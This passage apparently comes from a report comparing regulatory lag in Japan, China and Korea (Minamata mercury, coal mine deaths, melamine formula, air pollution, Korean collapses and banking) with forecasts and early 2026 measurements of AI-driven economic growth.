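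The strikes raised pay modestly compared with earlier market gains. Real wages had tripled over 16 years, growing about 7 percent a year. They rose by 7.8 percent in 1988 and 14.5 percent in 1989, or about 11 percent a year. If the earlier trend would have continued anyway, the strikes added around 4 percentage points a year for two years.

Evidence from other countries also counts against the idea that workers' leverage comes from low unemployment. Japan had almost no unemployment in 1960, but the Miike coal miners still lost their strike because cheap oil had made their work dispensable. Iran's oil workers had enormous leverage in 1978, when jobs elsewhere were disappearing, because the state depended on oil revenue. In Taiwan, where unemployment was about 2 percent, farmers won the most by voting and demonstrating.

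China offers the best comparison over time, because its ban on independent unions never changed. Laid-off state workers protested in large numbers around 2000, when many people in the cities were looking for jobs, and got little more than overdue allowances. In 2010, when factories on the coast were struggling to hire, workers at a Honda parts plant in Foshan struck for about two weeks and won raises of roughly a quarter to a third. They had also asked to elect their own union leaders, but the election came later, covered only some of the posts, and was supervised by the official union.

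## Accident, pollution and banking records on regulatory lag

Unlike striking workers, who know what they want and whom to ask for it, people who eat contaminated fish or drive over a badly welded bridge often learn of the danger only after someone has died, and then they need officials to act. In Japan, Korea and China, the regulatory lag, meaning the time from documented harm to an enforced rule, ranged from about one year to more than 40. Governments usually had a relevant law for years before they enforced it.

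### Seven cases with dates

| Case | First documented harm | First binding rule | Real enforcement | Lag | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury at Minamata, Japan | 1956 | 1958 | 1969 | 13 years | None, because the factory had stopped the process in 1968 |
| Sulfur oxides at Yokkaichi, Japan | 1961 | 1962 | 1972 | 11 years | Emissions fell from over 100,000 tons in 1971 to 17,000 in 1975 |
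| Coal mine deaths, China | 1960 | 1993 | 2001–2004 | Over 40 years | Deaths fell from 6,995 in 2002 to 333 in 2018 |
| Unsafe infant formula, China | 2004 | 1995 | 2008–2009 | 4–5 years | No poisoning on the scale of 2008 since |
| Fine particles in the air, China | 1994 | 1987 | 2013 | 19 years | Average exposure fell 32 percent by 2017 |
| Unsafe buildings and bridges, Korea | 1970 | 1962 | 1995 | 25 years | No collapse on the scale of 1995 since |
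| Reckless bank lending, Korea | 1997 | 1992 | 1998 | 1 year | Banks' capital rose from about 7 to nearly 11 percent of risky assets in two years |

"Real enforcement" here means the first year in which firms or officials suffered noticeable consequences for ignoring the rule, which is partly a matter of judgment. The starting dates are also debatable. The coal lag begins in 1960, long before China's boom, with an explosion at Datong that killed more than 680 miners, so rapid growth can't explain all of the lag. The Korean bank lag begins with the collapse of the steelmaker Hanbo in January 1997, but Korean banks had already needed rescuing from bad industrial loans in the 1980s, and counting from then would make the lag more than a decade.

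In every case, a binding rule existed at least six years before the government enforced it seriously. In four cases, the rule predated the first documented harm. Meanwhile, the activity kept growing. Japan's output rose by about 10 percent a year during its boom, and at that rate an economy becomes almost 3.5 times as large over a 13-year lag.

### Twelve years at Minamata

The chemical company Chisso was the main employer in Minamata, a coastal town in southern Japan. In April 1956 two sisters entered the company's hospital, according to Kumamoto University's *A Social History of Minamata Disease* (2022). On May 1 a factory doctor reported an unknown brain disorder to the local health center. Staff there traced similar cases back to 1953, and by January 1957 they had counted 54 patients, 17 of whom had died.

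The fish came under suspicion almost at once. McCormack and Yoshinaga (2004) recount in *Minamata* that a Kumamoto University team called for a fishing ban in February 1957, but the prefecture only advised residents not to eat the catch. In July 1959 the university's researchers blamed mercury, after matching the symptoms to those of poisoned factory workers in a 1940 British report. Chisso's doctors gave the factory's wastewater to cats, which developed the disease and died, and the company kept the result secret. That November an advisory panel told the health ministry that organic mercury was the cause, and the ministry dissolved the panel's subcommittee.

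The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which promoted industry, had pressed the health ministry not to blame Chisso. At the end of 1959 the company installed water treatment equipment and signed an agreement to pay victims small sums. The equipment was not designed to remove mercury, but newspapers reported that it would clean the water, and the dispute died down.

In 1965 a second outbreak appeared in Niigata, where another company used the same process. Chisso stopped the process in 1968, and the government officially accepted the cause that September. It first applied its wastewater law to Minamata Bay in 1969, when there was no mercury discharge left to regulate.

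Japan's Supreme Court later held the government liable for the spread of the disease from January 1960. *Developments in 2004 Judicial Decisions* reports the court's reasoning that, by the end of November 1959, the state knew many people had died, could have recognized that the mercury very probably came from Chisso, and had the means to measure mercury in the wastewater. Two water laws would also have let MITI order the factory to stop. On that view, finding the cause took about three and a half years of the lag, and at least eight more passed without action.

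The journalist Nobuo Miyazawa is harsher. He argues that the link between the fish and the disease was clear within six months, and that measures proposed in spring 1957 could have ended the outbreak within a year. This is a good argument, since a government can ban fishing without knowing which chemical is in the fish.

In *Fifty Years of Minamata Disease, Origin of Japan's Environmental Problems*, Japan's Ministry of the Environment says that officials probably waited because they were worried about the local economy and the country's rapid growth. Chisso was Japan's largest producer of acetaldehyde, which is used to make plastics.

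By 2004 the government had recognized 2,955 victims of the two outbreaks and turned down 16,289 applicants. In April 2026, 70 years after the first report, it was still planning its first health survey of the Minamata coast under a 2009 relief law, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Minamata Disease Survey as Early as This Year* (2026).

### Courts, cities and the press in Japan

Minamata was not even Japan's slowest case. A doctor reported the first cases of itai-itai disease, a painful softening of the bones, in 1946. The government took 22 years to accept that cadmium from a mine had caused it, according to *Has Japan Learned the Lessons of Past Pollution Crises?*

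Change came quickly once it started. In late 1970 parliament passed 14 pollution laws in a single session, and in 1971 the government set up an environment agency. The 1967 basic law on pollution had included the condition that environmental protection be in harmony with economic development, and parliament removed that condition in the 1970 session.

In *Development and Environmental Policy under Neo-Corporatism*, Mori credits the shift to a protest movement that had several ways to apply pressure. National newspapers reported each new case, anti-pollution candidates won seats on local councils, and victims sued. Most trade unions stayed out of the movement because they were organized within individual firms, and those firms were the polluters.

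Cities acted first. In 1964 a Socialist became mayor of Yokohama, where residents were fighting a planned coal-fired power station. He could not block a national project, but the company needed his approval to buy the land. In exchange, it promised to burn low-sulfur coal, use the best available equipment and admit city inspectors. The World Bank Institute's *Local Approaches to Environmental Compliance* (2005) reports that Yokohama's sulfur oxide emissions fell from an estimated 300 tons a day in 1966 to 60 in 1970. One agreement could hardly have caused the whole drop, but other cities copied the method, and by the late 1990s Japan had about 30,000 such agreements.

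In the steel city of Kitakyushu, factory workers' wives studied the pollution themselves and gave their results to the press. They petitioned the city to act rather than attack the factories, which paid their families' wages. The mayor feared losing the 1971 election and expanded the pollution office from 8 people to 47 in about a year. Local industry supported him because it expected a left-wing successor to be stricter.

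The courts made delay expensive. Between 1971 and 1973 victims won all four major pollution cases. In the Yokkaichi case, over asthma near a petrochemical complex, the judges held six companies jointly liable and shifted much of the burden of proof onto them. A firm could now cut its emissions and still owe money if a neighbor polluted. Companies therefore did something firms rarely do and lobbied the government for a precise rule on how much they had to cut.

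The 1970 laws came before any of these rulings, so the rulings cannot have caused them. Elections and press coverage fit the timing better as causes, and the courts supplied much of the enforcement. Mori also notes that local governments had collected evidence on pollution for about a decade without using it, and mostly began to police factories after the national laws and the rulings.

Yokkaichi also shows that an early rule can achieve little. Factories there opposed cleaner fuel, so in the 1960s the government had them build chimneys 100 to 200 meters high to disperse the smoke. The number of asthma patients kept rising. Emissions fell only in the 1970s, when the prefecture capped the total amount of sulfur oxides. The city of Kawasaki had introduced Japan's first caps on total pollution in 1972.

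Part of the improvement came from causes other than regulation. In Kitakyushu, energy savings and recycling account for a third of the long-run fall in sulfur dioxide, and the oil shocks of the 1970s gave firms a strong reason to save energy regardless of the law.

The pressure faded once the air looked cleaner. Until 1997, industry and MITI blocked a law requiring environmental assessments of new projects, and even then they won special treatment for power stations. Water pollution in lakes, which is harder to see than black smoke, barely improved.

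### China's coal mines

China's coal mines were for years the deadliest in the world. In March 1998 the central government handed its large mines, along with responsibility for their safety, to the provinces. In February 2001 it took back safety supervision. Jia and Nie (2011), in *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*, used these two changes to test whether local officials let mine managers take risks in exchange for bribes.

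In their model a mine can use a safe method or a cheaper dangerous one. The dangerous method pays when

extra profit after the bribe ≥ chance of an accident × chance of detection × fine

The official makes a similar calculation but risks the rest of a career rather than a fine. Handing the mines to provinces raises the official's share of the gains. A mine manager and an official who trust each other can also strike a deal more easily, so Jia and Nie checked whether the vice governor in charge of safety had been born in the province.

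Jia and Nie followed 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005. During the three years of provincial control, an average of 3.3 miners died for every million tons of coal. Provinces with a locally born safety governor had about 4 more deaths per million tons than the others. The difference did not appear before 1998 or after 2001, so it is unlikely that these provinces simply had more dangerous mines. The result held when they left out one extreme figure from 1998.

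The published version of *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie 2017) describes the link between decentralization and deaths only as a correlation. The study covers only the large state mines, which produced slightly less than half of China's coal in 2003.

Other industries had the same problem. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied companies listed on China's stock exchanges from 2008 to 2013. They counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had held a high government post. Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 workers, compared with 0.024 at the others, according to *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. After adjustments, the rate at connected companies was still two to three times as high. A company's rate also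 rose when connected executives joined and fell when they left.

Fisman and Wang found no public report of a major safety audit at any connected company, while the rate at similar unconnected companies was just under 5 percent. After a fatal accident, share prices at connected companies fell by up to 9 percent relative to others, and the well-connected executives often left. This suggests that connections kept inspectors away before an accident but gave little protection afterwards. However, companies do not hire former officials at random, and those planning to cut corners may be the most eager to do so.

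In 2004 the central government tried to change officials' incentives by giving each province a "death ceiling," an annual limit on accidental deaths in each of several categories, and publishing the results in the national press. Some provinces went further with a rule known as "no safety, no promotion." Reported deaths fell by about 45 percent between 2005 and 2012.

Some of that fall was fake. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared each province's reported deaths with its ceiling. At the end of the year, many totals were just below the ceiling and very few just above it. The nine-month totals showed no such pattern, so officials seem to have adjusted the numbers as the deadline approached. They had one way to do this for road accidents, because deaths more than seven days after the accident did not count.

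Manipulation on this scale could hardly explain the 95 percent fall in yearly coal mining deaths between 2002 and 2018, when output more than doubled. *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record* (Wright, 2021) concludes that the official figures almost certainly reflect a remarkable improvement. It attributes the speed of that improvement mainly to state policy, but also to a richer economy and a tighter labor market. Growth had made the problem worse, but it also helped to solve it by giving men alternatives to working in dangerous pits.

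### Contaminated milk

Suppliers to Sanlu, one of China's largest makers of infant formula, watered down their milk and added melamine, a chemical used in plastics. The standard test estimated protein from nitrogen, and melamine is about two-thirds nitrogen, so the milk passed. Melamine can cause kidney stones in babies.

Parents were complaining to Sanlu by the end of 2007. At the start of August 2008, a week before the Beijing Olympics, the company confirmed that its products contained melamine and told city officials, who did not tell the central government for weeks. The contamination became public in September, after the government of New Zealand, where Sanlu's foreign partner was based, alerted the Chinese government. About 300,000 children fell ill and six died. An editor at the newspaper *Southern Weekend* later wrote that his paper had known about sick babies in July but could not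 report on them before the Games. In Japan, by contrast, newspapers could report each outbreak as it happened.

Sanlu had also been exempt from routine government inspection, a privilege for brands with a good record. The government abolished such exemptions within days. A food safety law took effect in June 2009, with national standards and heavier penalties. The disaster sped up the law and probably made it stricter, but lawmakers had been working on a draft since December 2007.

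China had already had a formula scandal in 2004, when at least a dozen babies died in and around Fuyang after drinking fake formula with almost no protein in it. Closer attention to protein afterward may have given dishonest suppliers a reason to cheat on the protein test. Several agencies kept sharing responsibility for food until the government merged most of their work in 2013. That year Hong Kong limited departing travelers to two cans of formula each, because so many parents on the mainland still refused to buy Chinese brands.

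### Air pollution north of the Huai River

From the 1950s the Chinese state provided free or cheap coal for winter heating in cities north of the Huai River, which runs across the middle of eastern China. Cities to the south got none. Officials drew the line to save money, and people on either side of it lived in similar conditions apart from the coal smoke. Household registration made moving difficult, so most people breathed the air of the place where they were born.

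In 2013, Yuyu Chen, Avraham Ebenstein, Michael Greenstone and Hongbin Li used this line to estimate how the smoke affected health. They compared cities at increasing distances from the river and looked for a sudden change at the line. Between 1981 and 2000, the air just north of it contained about 55 percent more particles. Life expectancy there was about 5.5 years lower, almost entirely because of heart and lung disease.

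The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Adam Zelizer objected that the estimate depended on fitting a curve to the data on each side of the river. With straight lines, the gap shrank to less than two years and could have been due to chance. In 2017, Ebenstein, Greenstone and colleagues published a new study using newer data, covering 154 cities from 2004 to 2012, and a method less sensitive to the shape of the curve. They found 46 percent more particles north of the river and a life expectancy 3.1 years lower, a safer estimate than the earlier one.

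China passed an air pollution law in 1987, and a 1994 study linked Beijing's air to daily deaths. But the government had no standard for PM2.5, the fine particles that do the most damage, until 2012. The US embassy in Beijing had been publishing its own hourly PM2.5 readings since 2008. In January 2013 the readings came close to 900 micrograms per cubic meter, more than 30 times the daily limit the World Health Organization then recommended.

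That September the government announced a five-year plan with binding targets, including a 25 percent cut in PM2.5 around Beijing. Officials closed small boilers, tightened limits on power stations and restricted coal. Qiang Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimate that the average Chinese person's exposure to PM2.5 fell from 61.8 micrograms in 2013 to 42.0 in 2017, and attribute 91 percent of the fall to lower emissions and the rest to weather. The average PM2.5 level in China's cities was about 29 in 2024, almost six times the current World Health Organization guideline.

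China also had to change how it measured pollution. Cities had run their own monitoring stations, so the officials responsible for pollution also reported it. From late 2012 the central government replaced these with automatic stations that sent their readings straight to Beijing. Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu compared readings just before and just after each switch and found that reported levels of larger particles jumped by 35 percent. Many cities had therefore been understating their pollution, since the air had not become dirtier overnight.

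### Korea's bridge, department store and banks

On October 21, 1994, a section of the 15-year-old Seongsu bridge in Seoul fell into the Han River, killing 32 people. Investigators found poor welding, little maintenance and far more heavy traffic than its designers had planned for. Within three months, Korea passed a law requiring regular safety inspections of large structures.

The law did not prevent the collapse of the Sampoong department store on June 29, 1995, which killed 502 people. The owner had changed the design during construction and added a fifth floor that the columns could not safely carry. City officials had taken bribes to approve the changes. On the morning of the collapse, cracks spread across the top floor, but managers kept the store open. Later inspections found that about one in seven of South Korea's tall buildings needed rebuilding.

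Seoul had an earlier warning in 1970, when a block of its Wau apartments collapsed four months after completion, killing more than 30 people. Contractors had rushed the building and skimped on materials. Much of modern Seoul went up in the 25 years between the two collapses.

Regulation also lagged behind lending. In the mid-1990s Korea's finance ministry turned 24 small finance companies into merchant banks, bringing the total to 30. They borrowed abroad for a few months at a time and used the money to make multi-year loans to Korean conglomerates, some of which owned merchant banks. The central bank's supervisory office oversaw commercial banks, while the finance ministry did little to check on the merchant banks it had licensed. When foreign lenders refused to renew their loans in late 1997, the merchant banks could not repay them.

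A South Korean presidential commission proposed a single financial supervisor in 1997, but the bill stalled in parliament while the central bank and the finance ministry fought over it. Parliament passed it on December 29, less than four weeks after the International Monetary Fund agreed to lend. The new Financial Supervisory Commission opened in April 1998. It closed five commercial banks that June, and most of the merchant banks were gone within a few years.

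The new supervisor was also slow to act. From 1999 the government encouraged people to use credit cards, partly to make tax evasion harder, and card companies lent to almost anyone. Regulators did not tighten the rules until 2002, and the largest card company needed a rescue in 2003.

### Why enforcement came late

Chinese officials had little to gain from enforcing pollution rules, because until 2004 their promotion depended mainly on economic growth. The five-year plan for 2001 to 2005 called for a 10 percent cut in sulfur dioxide emissions, but emissions rose by about 28 percent. The next plan set the same target but tied it to officials' performance reviews, and emissions fell by about 14 percent. Scrubbers were available in both periods. They had become cheaper by the second, but probably not by enough to explain the reversal.

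Regulators were often responsible for the industries they were supposed to restrain. Until 1998 China's coal ministry set production goals and policed safety, and Korea's finance ministry licensed merchant banks and then supervised them. Local governments had less choice, since a town like Minamata had no other large employer. Separating oversight from responsibility for the industry seems to help, although China's separate safety agency still relied on local boards whose members answered to local leaders.

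Missing measurements made delay easier to defend, because a ministry that has not tested the wastewater can call the science uncertain. Unlike the other mechanisms, this one can be innocent. Nobody was testing milk for melamine because nobody expected to find it there. But at Minamata the state could have tested for mercury in 1959, and Chinese cities were measuring their air and misreporting the results.

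Visible disasters did the most to speed up regulation, but it mattered who saw them. Japan's 1958 water laws followed a protest by fishermen against a paper mill at Urayasu, on the edge of Tokyo. The deaths in Minamata, hundreds of miles away, had not led to a law, and officials did not apply the 1958 laws there. In Beijing, the smog affected the leaders who had the power to stop it.

Rules written in a hurry also tend to address the disaster that prompted them rather than the next one. Korea's law of January 1995 covered inspections of existing structures, but the main faults at the Sampoong department store were in its design and permits.

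### Was the delay rational?

Some economists defend the delay in controlling pollution. They argue that a poor country gains more from an extra factory than from cleaner air, and that if the economy grows 10 percent a year, a cleanup that costs 1 percent of output today will cost about half a percent in seven years. People also want cleaner air more as they get richer, and Japan and China both cracked down on pollution after incomes had risen a great deal.

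In *Japanese Environmental Pollution Experience*, Japan's Ministry of the Environment compares the estimated yearly cost of pollution damage with the estimated yearly cost of preventing it.

| Place | Damage, million yen a year | Prevention, million yen a year | Damage ÷ prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minamata | 12,631 | 123 | 103 |
| Jinzu River (itai-itai disease) | 2,518 | 620 | 4 |
| Yokkaichi | 21,070 | 14,795 | 1.4 |

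On these figures, delay at Minamata cost far more than it saved, even if they are wrong by a factor of ten. The costs and savings at Yokkaichi are much closer, and its damage figure is an estimate of what would have happened without controls. The case for delay is therefore strongest for widespread pollution from something useful, such as heating coal. In the winter of 2017, officials in northern China banned coal stoves before gas had reached some villages, and families went cold. The case is weakest where prevention was cheap, since testing milk or refusing to allow a fifth floor would have cost almost nothing compared with the lives lost.

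The Chinese evidence is also an objection to the view that lax enforcement was a deliberate national choice in favor of growth, because such a choice should have applied to everyone. Workers were more likely to die if their company had hired a former official, and miners were more likely to die if the governor responsible for safety was a local man. Those who died also had no say in any such choice and received little of the gain.

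### What latecomers could copy

Countries that industrialize late can save time by copying others. In the United States, annual coal mine deaths peaked at 3,242 in 1907 and did not fall to around 300 until about 1960. China cut its deaths from almost 7,000 to 333 in 16 years, with the help of equipment and inspection methods that other countries had already developed. It also had an existing model for its PM2.5 standard, since the annual limit matches an interim target of the World Health Organization.

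Copying existing rules did much less to make enforcement start sooner. Any country could copy Japan's 14 laws from 1970 on, yet China took 19 years to act on evidence of its air pollution, longer than Japan had taken at Yokkaichi. Korea adopted the international standard for bank capital in 1992, requiring commercial banks to hold capital worth 8 percent of their risky assets by the end of 1995. But it let banks count many doubtful loans as sound, and it did not apply the standard to merchant banks until after they had failed.

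## Forecasts and early measurements of AI-driven growth

Whether the East Asian booms are a useful guide to AI depends first on whether AI will make rich economies grow that fast. US output has grown an average of 3.1 percent a year since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Sustained rapid growth would mean more than double that rate for a generation.

Forecasts of how much AI will add to the economy differ by a factor of more than 100. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects it to raise US output by less than 2 percent in total over ten years. In 2024 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year to US output per worker. A paper for the European Central Bank's forum that year estimated that AI would add roughly 0.3 percentage points a year to euro-area productivity.

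The high forecasts come mostly from researchers close to the AI industry. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes GATE, a simulation of the world economy built at the research organization Epoch AI. In its default version, growth can pass 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of all tasks. Explosive growth, about 30 percent a year, requires AI that can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

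| Scenario | Yearly growth | Years to double | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich-country trend | 2% | 35 | 1.2 times |
| Acemoglu, United States | under 2.2% | 32 | 1.2 times |
| OECD, United States | 2.4–2.9% | 24–29 | 1.3 times |
| Sustained rapid growth | 7% | 10 | 2 times |
| GATE with added brakes, 40% of tasks | 12% | 6 | 3.1 times |
| GATE default, 30% of tasks | 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 times |
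| Explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 times |

The two American forecasts in the table are added to a 2 percent trend. The GATE figures are growth rates at one moment in a simulation, so the last column shows what would happen if those rates lasted.

### Why the low forecasts are low

Acemoglu's estimate rests on a short piece of arithmetic:

productivity gain = share of tasks AI takes over × average cost saving on those tasks

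Daron Acemoglu judged that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks and that using it would be profitable within ten years for 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Experiments with early chatbots suggested an average cost saving of about 14 percent. Multiplying that saving by the 4.6 percent share gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 percent over the decade. Extra investment raises the effect on output somewhat, but not above 2 percent. The OECD used a similar calculation but assumed faster adoption and larger savings.

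The inputs now look too low because they describe systems that helped people draft emails and answer customers, while current models can finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. But higher inputs change the answer less than one might expect. If AI took over 40 percent of all tasks and halved their cost, the gain would be 20 percent, or about 1.8 points of extra growth a year for ten years, after which the extra growth would stop.

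The formula counts savings on work that people already do. Its larger omission is anything AI might add by speeding up research or creating more workers.

### Labor that can be built

The case for explosive growth starts from the second of these. An economy can use its profits to build more factories but not more people, so eventually there is nobody to run the additional machines. If AI could do everything a worker does, firms could also reinvest their profits in more AI workers.

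Two reports gave this argument its present form, and both are now mainly of historical interest. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) notes that ten thousand years ago the world economy took about 3,000 years to double, and that it now takes 20 to 30. Davidson attributes this acceleration to a feedback loop in which new ideas let the world support more people, who then had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children, and growth has been roughly steady since. AI could restore the loop. New ideas would raise output, and some of that output could be spent on more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

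He put the probability of explosive growth this century at 10 percent or more. This was roughly the product of a more than 30 percent chance that human-level AI would arrive early enough and a more than one in three chance that explosive growth would then follow. Some forecasters now expect very capable AI much sooner. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor unaided.

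Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the argument into numbers. Their first version depends on returns to scale. In their model, growth keeps speeding up if

return on machines and AI workers + return on research > 1

Other economists have estimated the return on research in the United States at 0.32, a figure that accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The return on machines and AI workers then has to exceed only 0.68 to meet the condition. If doubling every factory and worker doubles output, as common sense suggests, that return is 1, well above the threshold.

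Their second version needs no new ideas at all. At 2023 hardware prices, running a computer with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $15,000 a year. A trillion dollars would therefore pay for 67 million digital workers, equal to two-fifths of the US labor force. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth passes 30 percent a year if the economy saves enough:

cost per AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (savings rate)^(10/7)

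If the computing for each AI worker costs $15,000, the required savings rate is 20 percent, which is ordinary for a rich country. If each worker needs three times as much computing, the rate rises to 43 percent, and at ten times as much the economy would have to save all of its income. Cheaper chips would lower the required rate.

In "Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu thought explosive growth by 2100 was about as likely as not. Regulation was one of the counterarguments they took most seriously, but they doubted that it could prevent explosive growth without lasting cooperation between governments.

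The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that these results follow almost automatically from the assumptions. It argues that the return on research will fall toward zero as the number of AI researchers grows, and compares AI workers to Qatar's migrant laborers, who are so plentiful that one more adds very little. It also questions whether there would be enough buyers for all the output.

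The first objection works well against growth that keeps accelerating. It is weaker against the second version of the argument, in which cheap workers make growth fast without any contribution from ideas. That growth could stop for lack of something that money can't quickly increase, such as land, electricity, or work that only people can do.

### How far the remaining tasks hold growth back

A cook with a machine that chops vegetables instantly still has to wait for the oven. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol. Tasks that don't improve take up a growing share of the work and eventually limit how fast the whole job gets done.

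The limit is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that production needs every task in fixed proportions, that AI does a share a of them in unlimited amounts, and that all workers move to the tasks that are left. Output can then rise to 1 ÷ (1 − a) times its old level. GATE is more forgiving, because it lets the economy make do with less of the scarce tasks and more of the abundant ones. A parameter, ρ, sets how far it can do so, and with GATE's default of −0.65 the ceiling becomes

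(1 − a)^(1/ρ − 1)

| Share of tasks AI does | Fixed proportions, all workers move | GATE's default, all workers move | GATE's default, no workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 70% | 3.3 times | 21 times | 6.4 times |

These ceilings ignore buildings, energy and raw materials, so they illustrate the disagreement rather than predict growth. If AI took over half of all tasks in ten years, the ceiling on output growth would be about 7 percent a year with fixed proportions and 19 percent with GATE's default. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is therefore about the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which nobody has measured for an economy like this.

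The last column bears on labor dislocation. With fixed proportions, output would not rise at all if nobody changed tasks, because the same people would still be doing the unautomated work. Workers who are slow to move, as Lehr and Restrepo found Americans in routine jobs to be, would then hold back growth as well as lose income. In GATE, growth depends much less on workers moving. One of the brakes that Potlogea and Ho added assumes that no worker ever switches tasks. Even with that brake and two others, growth reaches 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks. Growth could therefore be as fast as in any East Asian boom even if the displaced workers found no new work.

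The other two brakes are that developers capture only part of the value of their research and that investors are unsure how much AI will ever automate. Growth still becomes explosive around the point of full automation.

Some of GATE's predictions already look badly wrong. Its recommended investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, when a $500 billion commitment counted as enormous. The brakes lowered that only to about 15 percent of world output. Its default version has the world economy growing 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. They suspect that the world is investing too little, but concede that investors may see obstacles the model lacks. The second explanation seems stronger, since GATE leaves out the time firms take to adopt a technology and the robots needed for physical work. It also counts a task as automated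 once AI can do it, whether or not anyone uses AI for it.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Since 2025 the debate has shifted toward AI's effect on AI research, because laboratories already use their own models to build the next ones. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when this process would become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would speed up even without adding researchers or computers.

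Their rough test needs three quantities. The first is how much progress research effort produces. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given level, has tripled each year while research effort also tripled. The second is how much capability that progress adds. A tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The third is how much each point adds to research effort. For AI alone to provide the next tripling of effort, each point has to raise effort by about 15 percent, since seven such gains compound to roughly a tripling.

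The third quantity is the hardest to measure. Engineers at Anthropic reported working four times as fast with the company's models, which had gained 16 points since the first coding agent appeared in early 2025. That is a speedup of about 9 percent per point, below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a wider survey of technical workers, would be about 4 percent per point.

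The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 suggests. One recent estimate is that efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. With research effort still tripling, that would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, and the fourfold figure would exceed it. But effort is probably growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues say that the loop appears to be strengthening and that they can't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

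Such an acceleration might barely show up in output at first. AI might improve faster at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and optimizing code, than at the rest of the economy's work. Shortages of chips, electricity or data could also end a burst of progress.

Cunningham and colleagues expect transition costs to rise with the speed of change, and say that regulators, legal systems, democratic procedures and infrastructure might lag behind. Beyond these lags, they warn that rapid change could briefly give political elites extra power, which they could use to take over the institutions meant to restrain them. These risks are plausible, but they are not derived from the paper's equations. The support for them comes mainly from earlier books on AI and from the experience of American workers with Chinese imports.

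### Output and productivity in 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Sales to private domestic buyers, which exclude trade, inventories and government, grew at 5.8 percent. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, links the strong growth to AI data center construction, software spending and consumer spending.

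One quarter's growth is weak evidence of a trend. Growth was only 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, and the estimate for the third quarter of 2026 rose from 3.4 to 4.3 percent within four weeks. That 0.9-point revision is as large as the top of the OECD's range for AI's yearly effect.

Building data centers also adds to output whether or not the computers make anyone more productive, so a construction boom can't confirm a forecast about what AI will do. The addition is smaller than it looks because the United States imports much of the equipment. Axios reported an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that AI spending in late 2025 contributed about 0.75 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports and 0.14 points after. Econbrowser made the same point about the third quarter of 2026 and added that the biggest change from the previous quarter was in inventories, the goods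 that firms had made but not yet sold.

Productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better place to look for the effects of using AI. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), which came out before output was revised upward. Manufacturing productivity rose by only 0.3 percent. Over the year to the third quarter, nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1 percent, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

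American productivity grew about 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019, so the recent pace is roughly half a percentage point faster. If AI had caused all of that increase, the OECD's forecast would already be coming true, but the evidence that AI caused it is limited. The Kansas City Fed (2026) found that the pickup since 2022 is larger than the one before the pandemic but comes from fewer industries. The weakest contributors, which together produce about 64 percent of the economy's value, made no net contribution to it. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, found that industries using more AI had faster productivity growth, but that this explained little of the overall shift.

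Martha Gimbel, who directs the Budget Lab at Yale, told Quartz that the productivity data are "really, really noisy." A gain of half a point could reflect AI, the aftermath of the pandemic or later revisions. The comparison with the East Asian booms would require a gain of five points, which would be hard to miss, and there is no sign of one.

### Wide use, small gains

People have taken up AI much faster than earlier technologies. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory et al., 2025) noted that 40 percent of American employees said they used AI at work, up from 20 percent two years earlier. The internet took about five years to spread as far, and personal computers took 20 years to reach most homes. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) put the share of employees using AI at 53 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

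That number includes anyone who uses AI a few times a year. Only 16 percent said they used it daily. Firms are further behind. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although the share is above 60 percent in computing and publishing.

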